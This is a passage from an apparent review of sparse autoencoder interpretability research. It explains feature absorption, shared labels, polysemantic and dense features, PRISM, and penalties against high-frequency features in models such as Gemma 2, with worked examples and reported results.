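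### How absorption leaves exceptions in a feature

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified in *A is for Absorption*. A feature seems to track a general concept but does not fire on some arbitrary exceptions, where a more specific feature fires instead. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that does not fire on text about algebra because there is a separate "algebra" feature.

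The pressure to use few features explains why this happens. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model represents a passage about algebra as the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, $\mathbf{m}$ for mathematics and $\mathbf{a}$ for algebra. An SAE with a feature for each direction can rebuild the passage exactly, with two active features and a total activation of 2. But training can also rotate the algebra feature so that it points along

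$$\frac{\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{a}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This one feature, with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, now reconstructs the same passage exactly. Training favours this solution because it uses fewer features and has a smaller L1 penalty. The mathematics feature is no longer needed for algebra and does not activate there, although the model still represents the passage as mathematics.

Two features from Gemma 2 9B appear to show the result. An expert participant in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that feature 13143 fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Feature 13256 fired only on "state". The first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state".

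Each label looked accurate when read alone. "References to 'state'" fits feature 13256, and an explainer could not tell from the activating examples of feature 13143 that "state" is missing, because those examples contain only text on which the feature fires. The expert noticed the gap only when reading the two features side by side. The evidence is still one person's reading of a sample of excerpts. Running the model on many "sta" words would show whether "state" is the only exception.

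The label "words beginning with 'sta'" is over-broad here, and the more common the exception is, the lower the label's precision. If "state" made up 40% of all "sta" words in a corpus, precision would be at most 60%. Adding "except 'state'" would fix the label. But if a feature had dozens of unrelated exceptions, an accurate label would have to list them all and would no longer be concise.

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption in features that track the first letter of a word, using Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They found higher rates of absorption in SAEs that were wider (had more features) and sparser (had fewer active at once). Tian and colleagues found a consistent pattern in average sensitivity, which fell in wider SAEs and rose when more features were active at once. Absorption may therefore explain part of the decline in sensitivity, but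 Tian and colleagues did not measure how much.

### When many features share a label

An over-broad label may fit other features as well as its own. McCann calls this descriptive collision. He measured it by counting exact matches among the labels of the 722 hand-labelled features described earlier. There were only 235 different labels, and 593 features (82%) shared a label with at least one other, while 40% shared one with at least nine others.

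He also measured how far a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. Picking out one of 722 features requires $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. Once the label is known, the average amount still missing is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{722}\log_2 n_a \approx 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of features with label $a$. This is like having to choose between about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns", which 101 features share, accounts for 0.93 of the 2.85 bits, or about a third of the total.

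These figures probably do not apply to a whole dictionary. The features come from many layers of two models, and 13 of the 15 most common labels are about singular and plural words. Such a narrow collection will contain many repeated labels. But counting only identical wording misses some collisions. "Promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different labels, though they seem to mean the same thing. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, but he did not measure any.

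Whether a shared label is a fault depends on why the features share it. A model may represent the same concept in several layers, so the same label can be accurate for features in different layers. More than half of the repeated labels in McCann's data appear in at least two layers, and he accepts that some of this repetition may be harmless.

In other cases the label leaves out a real difference between features. Besides the algebra case, the notes on the "plural nouns" features mention scientific text, code and particular positions in a sentence. Adding such details to the labels would distinguish many of the features, so the problem would be that the labels are too short.

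The dictionary may also have divided one concept among several features. In a single part of one model, ten features have the label "she" and nine have the label "he". Counting shared labels doesn't show whether the features fire on the same tokens. If no two of the ten "she" features fire on the same token, the shares of tokens matching the label that they fire on add up to at most 100%, so the label's average precision across them is at most 10%. If they all fire on the same tokens, the label could be precise for every one of them, and the dictionary would contain ten near-copies.

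McCann proposes a test called discrimination scoring that could help. Each feature is matched with comparison features that fire on much of the same text. The scorer receives the feature's label and two texts, one where only that feature fires and one where only a comparison feature fires, and chooses the text that fits the label better. The label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another plural-noun feature. McCann has not run the test, but he estimates that with eight comparison features and four pairs of texts for each, it would take about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score.

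The result would depend heavily on how the test chooses comparison features. If it chooses them by counting overlap token by token, it will tend to miss absorbed pairs such as "sta" and "state", because those two features never fire on the same word. Kim and colleagues found that pair by looking for features with similar decoder directions, which McCann also mentions as a possible way to choose. A test that used this method would give the scorer "station" and "state" with the label "words beginning with 'sta'", and the scorer would have no basis for preferring either word.

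## What happens when one feature responds to several concepts?

Sometimes the examples on which a feature fires have no obvious common subject. An explainer that has to write one short description will either describe only some of them or choose a vague category that covers them all. The right label depends on why the examples differ, and there are three possible reasons.

A feature is polysemantic if it responds to any of several unrelated concepts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the hypothetical example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles.

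The feature may instead respond only when several conditions all hold. The "plural nouns" feature whose note mentions algebra would be an example. A label that describes only the grammar or only the subject is over-broad.

Finally, the feature may respond to one general concept that the explainer sees in fragments. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) describes a unit whose activating text fell into five groups. Some concerned times of day and others durations, but nearly all were about units of time. An explainer that saw only one group would write an over-narrow label.

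New test texts can tell these cases apart. Let A and B be the two things that the examples seem to have in common.

| Test text | A or B | A and B | One general concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without B | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| B without A | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| A with B | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Another member of the wider category, with neither A nor B | Silent | Silent | Fires |

For the algebra feature, the first two rows mean testing plural nouns in a recipe and singular nouns in an algebra textbook. Only the last row distinguishes a polysemantic feature from a general one. If the Socrates feature also fires on "Plato" and "Chicago", its concept is probably something like famous names. If the time feature fires on "fortnight", which appeared in none of the examples, that supports "units of time". Testing one new word is not enough, because absorption can stop an otherwise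 general feature from firing on some words.

Zhang and Wang applied a related test to artificial data, where they knew which concepts were present. They generated activations from 128 concepts, trained 210 small SAEs on them, and measured how consistently a single concept was present when a feature fired. If $r$ is the share of a feature's activations on which the concept is present, and $p$ is the share of all examples on which it is present, the score is

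$$\frac{r-p}{1-p}$$

Suppose each concept is present in 5% of examples. If a feature fires only when A and B are both present, then A is present every time it fires, so $r=1$ and the score is 1. If a feature fires on A half the time and on B the other half, $r \approx 0.5$ and the score is about 0.47. The test therefore penalises features that respond to either concept, but not features that require both.

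The real averages were only 0.08 to 0.11, so the typical feature fired mostly without the concept that matched it best. In a separate analysis of 105 of these SAEs, the features also correlated much better with the best "A or B" combination than with the best "A and B" combination (0.62 versus 0.14 for the features that accounted for most of the activation). These SAEs had at most 1,024 features and the data were much simpler than language, so the figures do not apply to real dictionaries. However, the results show that training an SAE can produce heavily mixed features even when the data consist of separate concepts.

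### Why does training produce mixed features?

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that mixed features are often the best solution to the problem an SAE has to solve. They describe an SAE by three quantities:

- The *rate* is the average number of features active at once.
- The *distortion* is the average squared error of the rebuilt activations.
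- The *polysemanticity* measures how far the features' directions are from those of single concepts.

For a dictionary of $m$ features with directions $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i$, and true concepts with directions $\mathbf{v}_\ell$, the third quantity is

$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\cos^2(\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i,\mathbf{v}_\ell)\Big)$$

A feature that points exactly along one concept adds 0 to the sum. An equal mixture of two concepts at right angles to each other adds 0.5, and an equal mixture of four adds 0.75.

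Ordinary training optimizes for low rate and low distortion but ignores $P$. A limit on $P$ rules out some SAEs, so by definition the best remaining one either has the same rate and distortion as before or is worse on at least one of them. Mencattini and colleagues use a toy model to find out when the limit makes rate or distortion worse. In this model, every concept is either present or absent, and all concept directions are at right angles. The model's activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. Each feature writes either one concept or a sum of several, so the squared error is the number of concepts that the SAE omits or wrongly adds.

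In an invented example, an SAE has room for two features, but its data contain three concepts: judges, courtrooms and football. Out of 1,000 inputs, 40 involve a judge, 35 a courtroom and 50 football. Judges and courtrooms appear together in 30 inputs, and football never appears with either.

| Dictionary | Total error | Total activations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Judge" and "football" | 35 | 90 | 125 |
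| "Judge with courtroom" and "football" | 15 | 80 | 95 |

If each feature represents one concept, the better dictionary leaves out courtrooms, the rarest concept, and misses all 35 of them. The mixed dictionary misses only the 10 judges without a courtroom and the 5 courtrooms without a judge. It also uses fewer activations, because one activation covers two concepts.

In a dictionary with one concept per feature, each occurrence of a concept adds either one activation or one unit of error, as long as no feature fires without its concept and no two features duplicate each other. Error and activations therefore add up to the total number of concept occurrences, here 125. To match the mixed dictionary's error of 15, such a dictionary would need at least 110 activations, compared with the mixed dictionary's 80. Adding a third feature would remove the error but raise the number of activations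 to 125, so mixing concepts can be advantageous even when there is room for a feature for each one, as happens in absorption.

The general condition is short. Let $i$ be the omitted concept, $j$ the concept it might join and $k$ the third one, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that exactly $i$ and $j$ are present. If two features may be active at once, joining $i$ and $j$ reduces the error when

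$$p_{ij}+p_{ijk} > p_j+p_{jk}$$

The left side is the probability that $i$ and $j$ occur together, and the right side is the probability that $j$ occurs without $i$. Joining them therefore helps when $i$ is present on more than half of the inputs that contain $j$, as in the example, where the share is 30 out of 40. If the SAE may use only one feature at a time, the condition becomes $p_{ij}+p_{ijk} > p_j$, which is easier to meet, so a stricter sparsity limit favors mixing.

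Mencattini and colleagues emphasise that the outcome depends on how often concepts occur together, and that correlation is at best a rough guide to this. Under their inequality, if courtrooms appeared on 60% of inputs and judges and football each on 70%, all independently, the mixture would still win even though the correlation would be zero. If courtrooms appeared only on inputs with judges, and on 40% of those, the correlation would be high but the mixture would lose. The distinction matters less for rare concepts, because a rare concept can appear on more than half of another's inputs only if the two are strongly associated.

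This theory explains only part of the problem. The mixed feature in the toy model fires when both of its concepts are present, so it behaves like an "and" feature, although its direction is a mixture and $P$ counts it as polysemantic. In this model, a feature would not combine Socrates with Los Angeles unless the two often appeared together. The theory explains more when features can take any strength. A feature pointing halfway between two concepts of strength 1 receives an input of about 1.41 when both are present and 0.71 when only one is. If its threshold is below 0.71, it fires on either concept alone, but more weakly than on both together. Its strong examples would then suggest "and" and its weak ones "or", which is another reason a feature's meaning can seem to shift with activation strength.

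The real concepts in a language model are unknown, so nobody can calculate $P$ for an actual SAE. Mencattini and colleagues instead tested whether existing measures of interpretability follow the predicted trade-off. They compared pairs of SAEs trained on Gemma in which one had lower or equal rate and distortion, and expected that SAE to be more polysemantic. The automated interpretability score, which depends on generated labels, gave the opposite ordering in 89% of pairs for one design, where chance would give 50%. This is weaker evidence against the score than it looks, because the theory concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible at a given rate and distortion, and nobody trained these SAEs to minimise polysemanticity. One SAE could therefore be better than another on rate, distortion and polysemanticity.

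### Writing several labels with PRISM

If a feature does respond to several concepts, an obvious remedy is to give it several labels. PRISM, the method of Kopf and colleagues, groups the activating text before any labelling takes place:

1. It runs the model over 512-token excerpts of web text and calculates the average activation of a neuron or feature on each one. From the top 1% of excerpts it takes 1,000, spread evenly across that range.
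2. A second model converts each excerpt into a vector that represents its content. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the vectors into five groups.
3. For each group, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from Google, receives the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation. The most active tokens are in brackets. It writes a short description of what they have in common.
4. PRISM converts the five descriptions into vectors and calculates the average similarity between all pairs. Low similarity suggests a polysemantic unit, and high similarity suggests that the five groups are fragments of one concept.

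OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single concept. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. These labels alone do not prove that the neuron is polysemantic, because the groups may overlap more than their descriptions suggest. For example, the phrase "a week" would fit two of them.

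To test the labels, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts for each one and compared the unit's activations on these texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. They scored each label by AUC, the probability that a text written for the label activates the unit more strongly than a random text does. They did this for about 60 units in each of four models.

| Units tested | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Existing single label |
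|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The comparison between the first and last columns favours PRISM, because it gets five attempts and the other method gets one. Labels taken from other neurons had an average AUC of 0.52 on GPT-2 XL neurons, but the best of five had 0.65. PRISM's best labels for these neurons scored 0.85, well above that, so they are informative. For SAE features, the best of five labels did no better than a single label, and the average label did no better than chance.

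Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than SAE features, but the procedure suits neurons better. If a feature fires on 10 tokens per million, at most about 0.5% of 512-token excerpts can contain one of its activations. At least about half of the excerpts in the top 1% therefore contain none, and PRISM may be grouping text unrelated to the feature. The scoring also works against sparse features, because many texts leave them at zero and the AUC formula counts a tie as a failure. This could help explain how an average AUC falls below 0.5.

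On the similarity measure, the Gemma SAE features were the most monosemantic units in all the layers tested, while the descriptions of Llama neurons were often hardly more alike than descriptions picked at random. We would expect this pattern if SAEs separate concepts that neurons mix. However, labels that fit their feature badly can still resemble one another, so the similarity scores depend on the quality of the labels. In a small human check, one of the researchers labelled the groups for six units without seeing PRISM's descriptions, and the resulting ratings of polysemanticity correlated highly with the automatic scores.

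### Atomic interpretable units

PRISM analyses one feature at a time, while Zhang and Wang consider the whole dictionary. They say that if researchers are to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its features, those features should be *atomic interpretable units*. A unit is atomic if researchers can attribute an output to it directly, without breaking it down further. Ideally, units and concepts match one to one.

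The definition sets four requirements: no feature mixes concepts, no two features duplicate a concept, no concept is missing, and no feature is dead. A fifth requirement is that few features are active at once, because people need to be able to read the explanation. The definition applies to a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail.

Most tests give every feature equal weight, although some matter far more than others. Zhang and Wang measure a feature's *dominance*, which is its average share of the total activation at a token. Across more than 600 SAEs, the ten features that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation, in dictionaries of thousands of features or more. They then ranked features by dominance and tested labels from each quarter of the ranking. The explainer wrote a label of up to 15 words from a feature's 20 strongest examples. The scorer used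 the label to put three other examples in order of activation strength, which guessing would get right one time in six.

The scorer was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small, but the dominant features scored lower in 65% of the SAEs. The gap persisted when the researchers compared features that fire about equally often, and when they allowed longer labels. In two SAEs chosen for their large gaps (11.8 and 9.5 percentage points), a standard yes-or-no test on the same features showed almost no gap, which is what Zhang and Wang mean by calling the polysemanticity hidden.

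The ranking test does not count a feature's concepts, so it can't show how many features are polysemantic. A label may also fail because it describes only the strongest examples, or because the feature's meaning changes with context, as happens with some dense features. The result also varies across models. Among SAEs for three sizes of Qwen3, only 42% to 50% had a gap in the expected direction, which is no more than chance would produce. For Gemma 2 9B, the share was 75%.

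The evidence on redundancy is clearer. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Redundant features can fire on different text. In an SAE for the model Pythia-160M, feature 41902 fires on "the", while feature 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only seven times together. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts made "aim" more likely as the next token, by similar amounts on average. Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*, where several features write nearly the same thing into the model, each in its own context. Each shard is then an "and" feature that combines a shared concept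 with a particular context. A label that names only the concept will be over-broad for every shard, and the shards may all receive the same label.

The frequency of sharding is harder to estimate. Of the pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, but so did 80% of comparison pairs with dissimilar directions. Separate firing is normal for sparse features, so it is weak evidence of sharding. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, read examples from the separated pairs. It consistently found two branches of one broader concept, such as "they" and "he or she" within third-person pronouns, in 15.8% of them, compared with 3.3% of comparison pairs. About half of all cases had too little evidence to judge.

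### Can every feature be split into finer meanings?

The number of meanings a feature has arguably depends on how finely they are divided. Units of time can be split into hours, days and years, and days into weekdays and weekends. PRISM finds five groups for every unit because Kopf and colleagues set the number to five, and they leave the effect of changing it to future work. A different number, or a different model for comparing texts, would give different groups. The atomic unit framework also depends on how finely concepts are divided, since a feature that matches one concept at one level of detail covers several at a finer level.

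The objection is right about the number of groups, but that doesn't make the difference between a general feature and a polysemantic one arbitrary. We can test for the difference without counting groups, by checking whether the feature also responds to the rest of the category that would unite the groups.

Suppose the label "units of time" matches 1,000 tokens per million, and the time feature fires on 900 of them and nowhere else. The label has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, however many groups someone sorts the activating text into. Now suppose the Socrates and Los Angeles feature fires on 100 tokens per million, and the label "names of people and places" covers all of them but matches 20,000 tokens per million in total. The label's precision is then 0.5%, and merging the two groups into one does not improve it.

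This suggests that it is better to count the separate parts in the shortest description that reaches a stated precision and recall than to count the groups a clustering method finds. The time feature needs one part and the other needs two, however finely one divides the text. The count still depends on the thresholds and on the language, because a category with no common name in English may need several parts, but researchers can state both in advance.

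Counting in this way also separates polysemantic features from unlabellable ones. "Socrates or Los Angeles" describes its feature perfectly in four words. An explainer may never write that label if its prompt forbids listing possible interpretations, but that failure comes from the format. A feature with twenty unrelated meanings is unlabellable within any reasonable length limit, because an accurate description would have to list most of them.

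## What do features that fire on a tenth or more of all tokens represent?

Most SAE features are inactive on nearly all text, but a few fire on more than 10% of tokens. Labels for these dense features can be badly wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists features that fire on over 90% of tokens but have very specific labels. One, labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", fires on more than 96% of tokens. If 1% of a corpus is about climate change, the recall of this label is about 1%. Its precision is probably around 96%, but the label "recipes" would have about the same precision, because the feature fires on almost every token.

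In 2025, researchers found that many dense features, which had been assumed to be mostly noise, represent information the model maintains throughout a text. The same year, a different team at Google DeepMind showed how to train SAEs with very few dense features.

### How common are dense features?

In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B and counted how often each feature fired in roughly 10 million tokens. Fewer than 0.06% of the features, or fewer than 80 per dictionary, were dense. These tended to be less interpretable than the others, though the tendency was weaker in sparser SAEs. The pattern may extend beyond language. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts molecular structure, almost no feature in a high-frequency band had a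 clear interpretation.

Dense features make up a small share of the dictionary partly because the average number of features active at a token limits how many there can be. That average equals the sum of all the features' frequencies, where a feature's frequency is the share of tokens on which it fires. If the average is 60, at most 600 features can be dense, since $600 \times 10\% = 60$. This limit is the same whether the dictionary has 16,000 features or a million.

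The share of the dictionary that a kind of feature makes up is a poor guide to how often a researcher will encounter it. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, an average of 60 are active per token, and 30 features in the dictionary each fire on 20% of tokens. Those 30 make up about 0.2% of the dictionary but account for 6 of the 60 features active on an average token.

| | Number of features | Share of the dictionary | Active at an average token | Share of active features |
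|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense features | 30 | 0.2% | 6 | 10% |
| All others | 16,354 | 99.8% | 54 | 90% |

Among the labels of all the features active at one token, about one in ten belongs to a dense feature, but a study that samples features from the dictionary at random will rarely include one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate 405 features. If 0.06% of features are dense, a random sample of that size contains 0.24 dense features on average.

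The usual summary of label quality has the same blind spot. If $s_i$ is the label score of feature $i$ and there are $M$ features, the ordinary average is $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i$, which gives every feature equal weight. To find the average score of the labels that a reader actually meets, one can instead draw at random from all the activations in a corpus. Feature $i$ then comes up with probability $\omega_i / \sum_j \omega_j$, so the expected score is

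$$S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i s_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

Suppose the labels of the dense features in the example score 0.1 and all others score 0.7. The ordinary average is 0.699, almost the same as the 0.7 it would be without the dense features. The weighted average is $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.64$.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend reporting the weighted score alongside the ordinary one. In their extreme example, the model has $N$ activations at each token, and an SAE could use $N$ features to rebuild nearly all of them and the rest of a very large dictionary to represent particular pairs of words. Almost every feature would have an excellent label, so the ordinary average would be high, even though the $N$ features that rebuild most of the activations would have none. The weighted score would be low. But it counts weak and strong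 activations equally, so it measures how often a feature fires, not how much it contributes.

Dense features are also awkward to test, because few excerpts contain no activation. If a feature fires on 20% of tokens, independently at each token, the chance that a 32-token excerpt contains no activation is $0.8^{32}$, or about 0.08%. Real dense features often fire in long runs, which leaves more excerpts without activations, but those excerpts are still an unusual sample of text. Tests of single tokens or of activation strength suit these features better.

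### The case that dense features are artefacts

Smith and colleagues argue that the standard training method does little to prevent dense features. They worked with JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature has its own learned threshold and any value below it becomes zero. The standard penalty for these SAEs is a constant $\lambda$ times the number of features that fire at a token. Averaged over a batch of text, this comes to

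$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \omega_i = \lambda M \bar{\omega}$$

where $\bar{\omega}$ is the mean frequency of the features. The penalty depends on the mean and on nothing else. Four features that each fire on 5% of tokens incur the same penalty as one that fires on 17% and three that fire on 1%, because both sets of frequencies add up to 20%. If the uneven arrangement rebuilds the activations slightly better, training will favour it. SAEs that keep the $K$ largest activations are open to the same problem, since $K$ also fixes only the total.

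The team's remedy was to add a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \omega_i\left(1+\frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The constant $\omega_0$ is the frequency at which the extra term equals the original one. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the four equal features in the example now incur a penalty of $0.30\lambda$ and the uneven set $0.49\lambda$. Making a feature fire slightly more often raises the penalty by $\lambda(1+2\omega_i/\omega_0)$ per unit of frequency. That rate is $1.02\lambda$ for a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens and $5\lambda$ for one that fires on 20%, so the extra term barely affects rare features. Smith and colleagues kept the original term because a penalty on squared frequencies alone would penalize rare features too little, and the dictionary would lose its rarest features along with its most frequent ones.

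They trained SAEs with 131,000 features on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, setting $\omega_0$ to 0.1 or 0.01. They compared these with standard JumpReLU SAEs, SAEs that keep the $K$ largest activations, and Gated SAEs, an earlier design that also applies thresholds but usually trains with an L1 penalty. To score a label, they had a language model estimate the strongest activation in each of several excerpts, then calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

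The new penalty removed most of the dense features and left the frequencies of the others largely unchanged, especially with $\omega_0 = 0.1$. SAEs trained with it reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than standard JumpReLU SAEs with the same number of active features, but still compared favourably with the other two designs. In 2024 Rajamanoharan and colleagues had thought it plausible that dense features gave JumpReLU SAEs their advantage over Gated SAEs. This result suggests that JumpReLU SAEs can keep that advantage with few dense features.

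The effect on labels depended on which score was used. The ordinary average showed no clear pattern, though both kinds of JumpReLU SAE scored slightly lower than the others. The weighted average tended to be higher with the new penalty than with the standard one. In most SAEs the weighted average fell as more features were active at once, but with the new penalty it eventually began to rise again, which the team could not explain. Gated SAEs seemed to have the best weighted scores when few features were active.

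In the JumpReLU SAEs that the team examined closely, features that fired more often had lower-scoring labels. This is evidence that dense features are hard to label, but it does not show that they are meaningless.

#### Does the penalty remove noise or break up structure?

A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the team's 2025 research update that describes the penalty, objected that dense features might be components of something the model represents on most tokens. Such a feature would fire often and look uninterpretable at a glance. Splitting it into rarer features would then move the dictionary further from what the model represents, even if the label scores improved. The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter at all. The standard penalty at least relates to a principled goal, describing the activations as briefly as possible.

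The team, which had listed much the same doubt in its own conclusions, replied that the problem was "pretty plausible". It had released the penalty as an idea for others to try, without claiming it was better than standard training. One team member added that a training method needs no principled justification if the evaluation measures the right thing. The reader agreed, but doubted that automatic label scores measure the right thing.

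The weighted scores offer some evidence on this point, because splitting a feature does not by itself raise the weighted average. If the penalty splits a feature that fires on 20% of tokens and scores 0.1 into four that fire on 5% each and also score 0.1, the four contribute as much to the average as the original did. The average must therefore have risen because the new features scored better or because other features improved. But a rarer feature can score better without being more meaningful, because random text is less likely to expose a vague label.

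### The case that dense features are real

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from the training method or from the model. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and found its dense features. The directions of these features span a subspace, the set of all their weighted sums. The researchers deleted the part of the activations in this subspace and trained a new SAE on the remainder. For comparison, they trained a third SAE after deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

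The new SAE had almost no dense features, while the comparison SAE still had plenty. If the training method produced dense features regardless of its data, the new SAE should have had about as many as before. Longer training didn't remove dense features from the original SAEs, where their number levelled off within the first 100,000 steps.

The experiment shows that dense features depend on a particular part of the model's activations, but on its own it does not show that this part means anything. An SAE reduces its reconstruction error most by reconstructing directions in which the activations vary a lot, so it might use dense features for those directions whatever they represent. The comparison removed the same number of features, but those features may have accounted for much less of the variation.

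#### A stable subspace with unstable features

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different dense features within it. If so, a label for one of these features may describe something specific to one training run.

A simplified example shows why this can happen. Suppose the model represents two quantities along perpendicular directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. An SAE could have one feature for each direction or use two mixtures of them, $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$. If both quantities are present at every token, either choice generally takes two activations per token, so a penalty on the number of activations does not favor the unmixed pair. If each quantity is present on only 1% of tokens and they rarely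 coincide, a token with one quantity present takes two activations with the mixtures but only one with the unmixed features. A sparsity penalty therefore helps separate rare concepts but does little to separate concepts that are always present.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their dense features may be mixtures of this kind. For instance, features that track a token's position in its sentence are hard to tell apart from those that track its position in its paragraph.

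#### Opposite pairs

Dense features tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score:

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\big[\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\cdot\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ contains the encoder weights of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If feature $i$ has a partner with both cosines at −0.95, its score is 0.90. Two near-copies of the same feature would also score highly, because both cosines would be close to 1, but the researchers checked for such copies and found none.

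Most dense features scored above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in SAEs that keep the $K$ largest activations.

A likely reason for the pairs is that a feature's activation cannot be negative. If the model represents a quantity that varies in both directions around a midpoint, the SAE needs one feature for values above the midpoint and another for values below it. When the quantity is present at every token, each feature may fire on up to half of all tokens. Labelling them separately gives the explainer only half of the scale at a time, so a single label that names the quantity and its two ends would describe the pair better.

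### Six classes of dense feature

Sun and colleagues then looked for what the dense features track, using Google's public SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They describe six classes of dense feature and give an automatic test for each.

| Class | What the feature follows | Requirement for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with the distance stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
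| Context-binding | A main topic of the current text | Over 75% of changes caused by steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in the ten weakest directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 when word class predicts firing |
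| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

The researchers chose the cut-offs for illustration, and a few features passed more than one test. Dense features in early layers mostly track the current token and its position, those in the middle layers track topics, and those in the last layers relate to the model's output. Position and alphabet features follow simple rules that a set of short excerpts may not reveal. The other four classes present different labelling problems.

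#### Context-binding features

Some dense features in the middle layers fire on long unbroken stretches of text. Such a feature seems to have a specific topic within a document, but the topic differs between documents. Features 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 are an opposite pair. In one text, they seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference.

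Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses such a direction as a register, which marks the topic that is active at the moment. To test this, they steered the model with each pair:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of web text and collected the passages in it, at least five tokens long, on which each feature of the pair had fired.
2. They let the model continue the text. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the continuation was closer to the first feature's passages or the second's, or whether this was unclear.
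3. They repeated the continuation after removing both features' directions from the activations and adding one of them back at twice its earlier strength in that text.
4. They counted the cases in which steering changed the judgement, and the share of these in which it changed towards the feature they had added.

For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes went the expected way, as did 76.5% for one pair in layer 12. Steering brought up topics that belonged to the text being continued. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when it compared continuations with passages from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the passages came from other texts. For the casino pair, the rates were 4% and 71%.

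The gap is good evidence against a fixed, concrete topic such as the Golden Gate Bridge, because passages for a feature with such a topic should resemble one another across texts. It is weaker evidence for a register, because a feature with a very abstract meaning could produce the same gap, since its passages would also look unrelated across texts. Sun and colleagues say they cannot rule out an abstract meaning.

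An explainer can mislabel a feature in two ways, as Gemini did with feature 7541. When its five examples of the feature came from one text, Gemini wrote over-narrow labels that fit only that text, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, or trauma and its effect on children's mental health. When the five examples came from different texts, it wrote labels so vague that they fit almost any text, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

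#### Nullspace features and the model's uncertainty

After its last layer, a language model multiplies its activations by an unembedding matrix to score every possible next token. Some directions in activation space have almost no effect on these scores. Together they form a quasi-nullspace, and the activations have surprisingly large components in it.

Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the least effect and measured how much of each feature's encoder weight lies in them. In layer 25, 99.6% of features fell below their threshold of 0.2. Of those above it, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of all the dense features in that layer. The dense features above the threshold are hard to interpret, both from the text on which they fire and from the tokens they promote, which are mostly strings that were rare in the model's training data.

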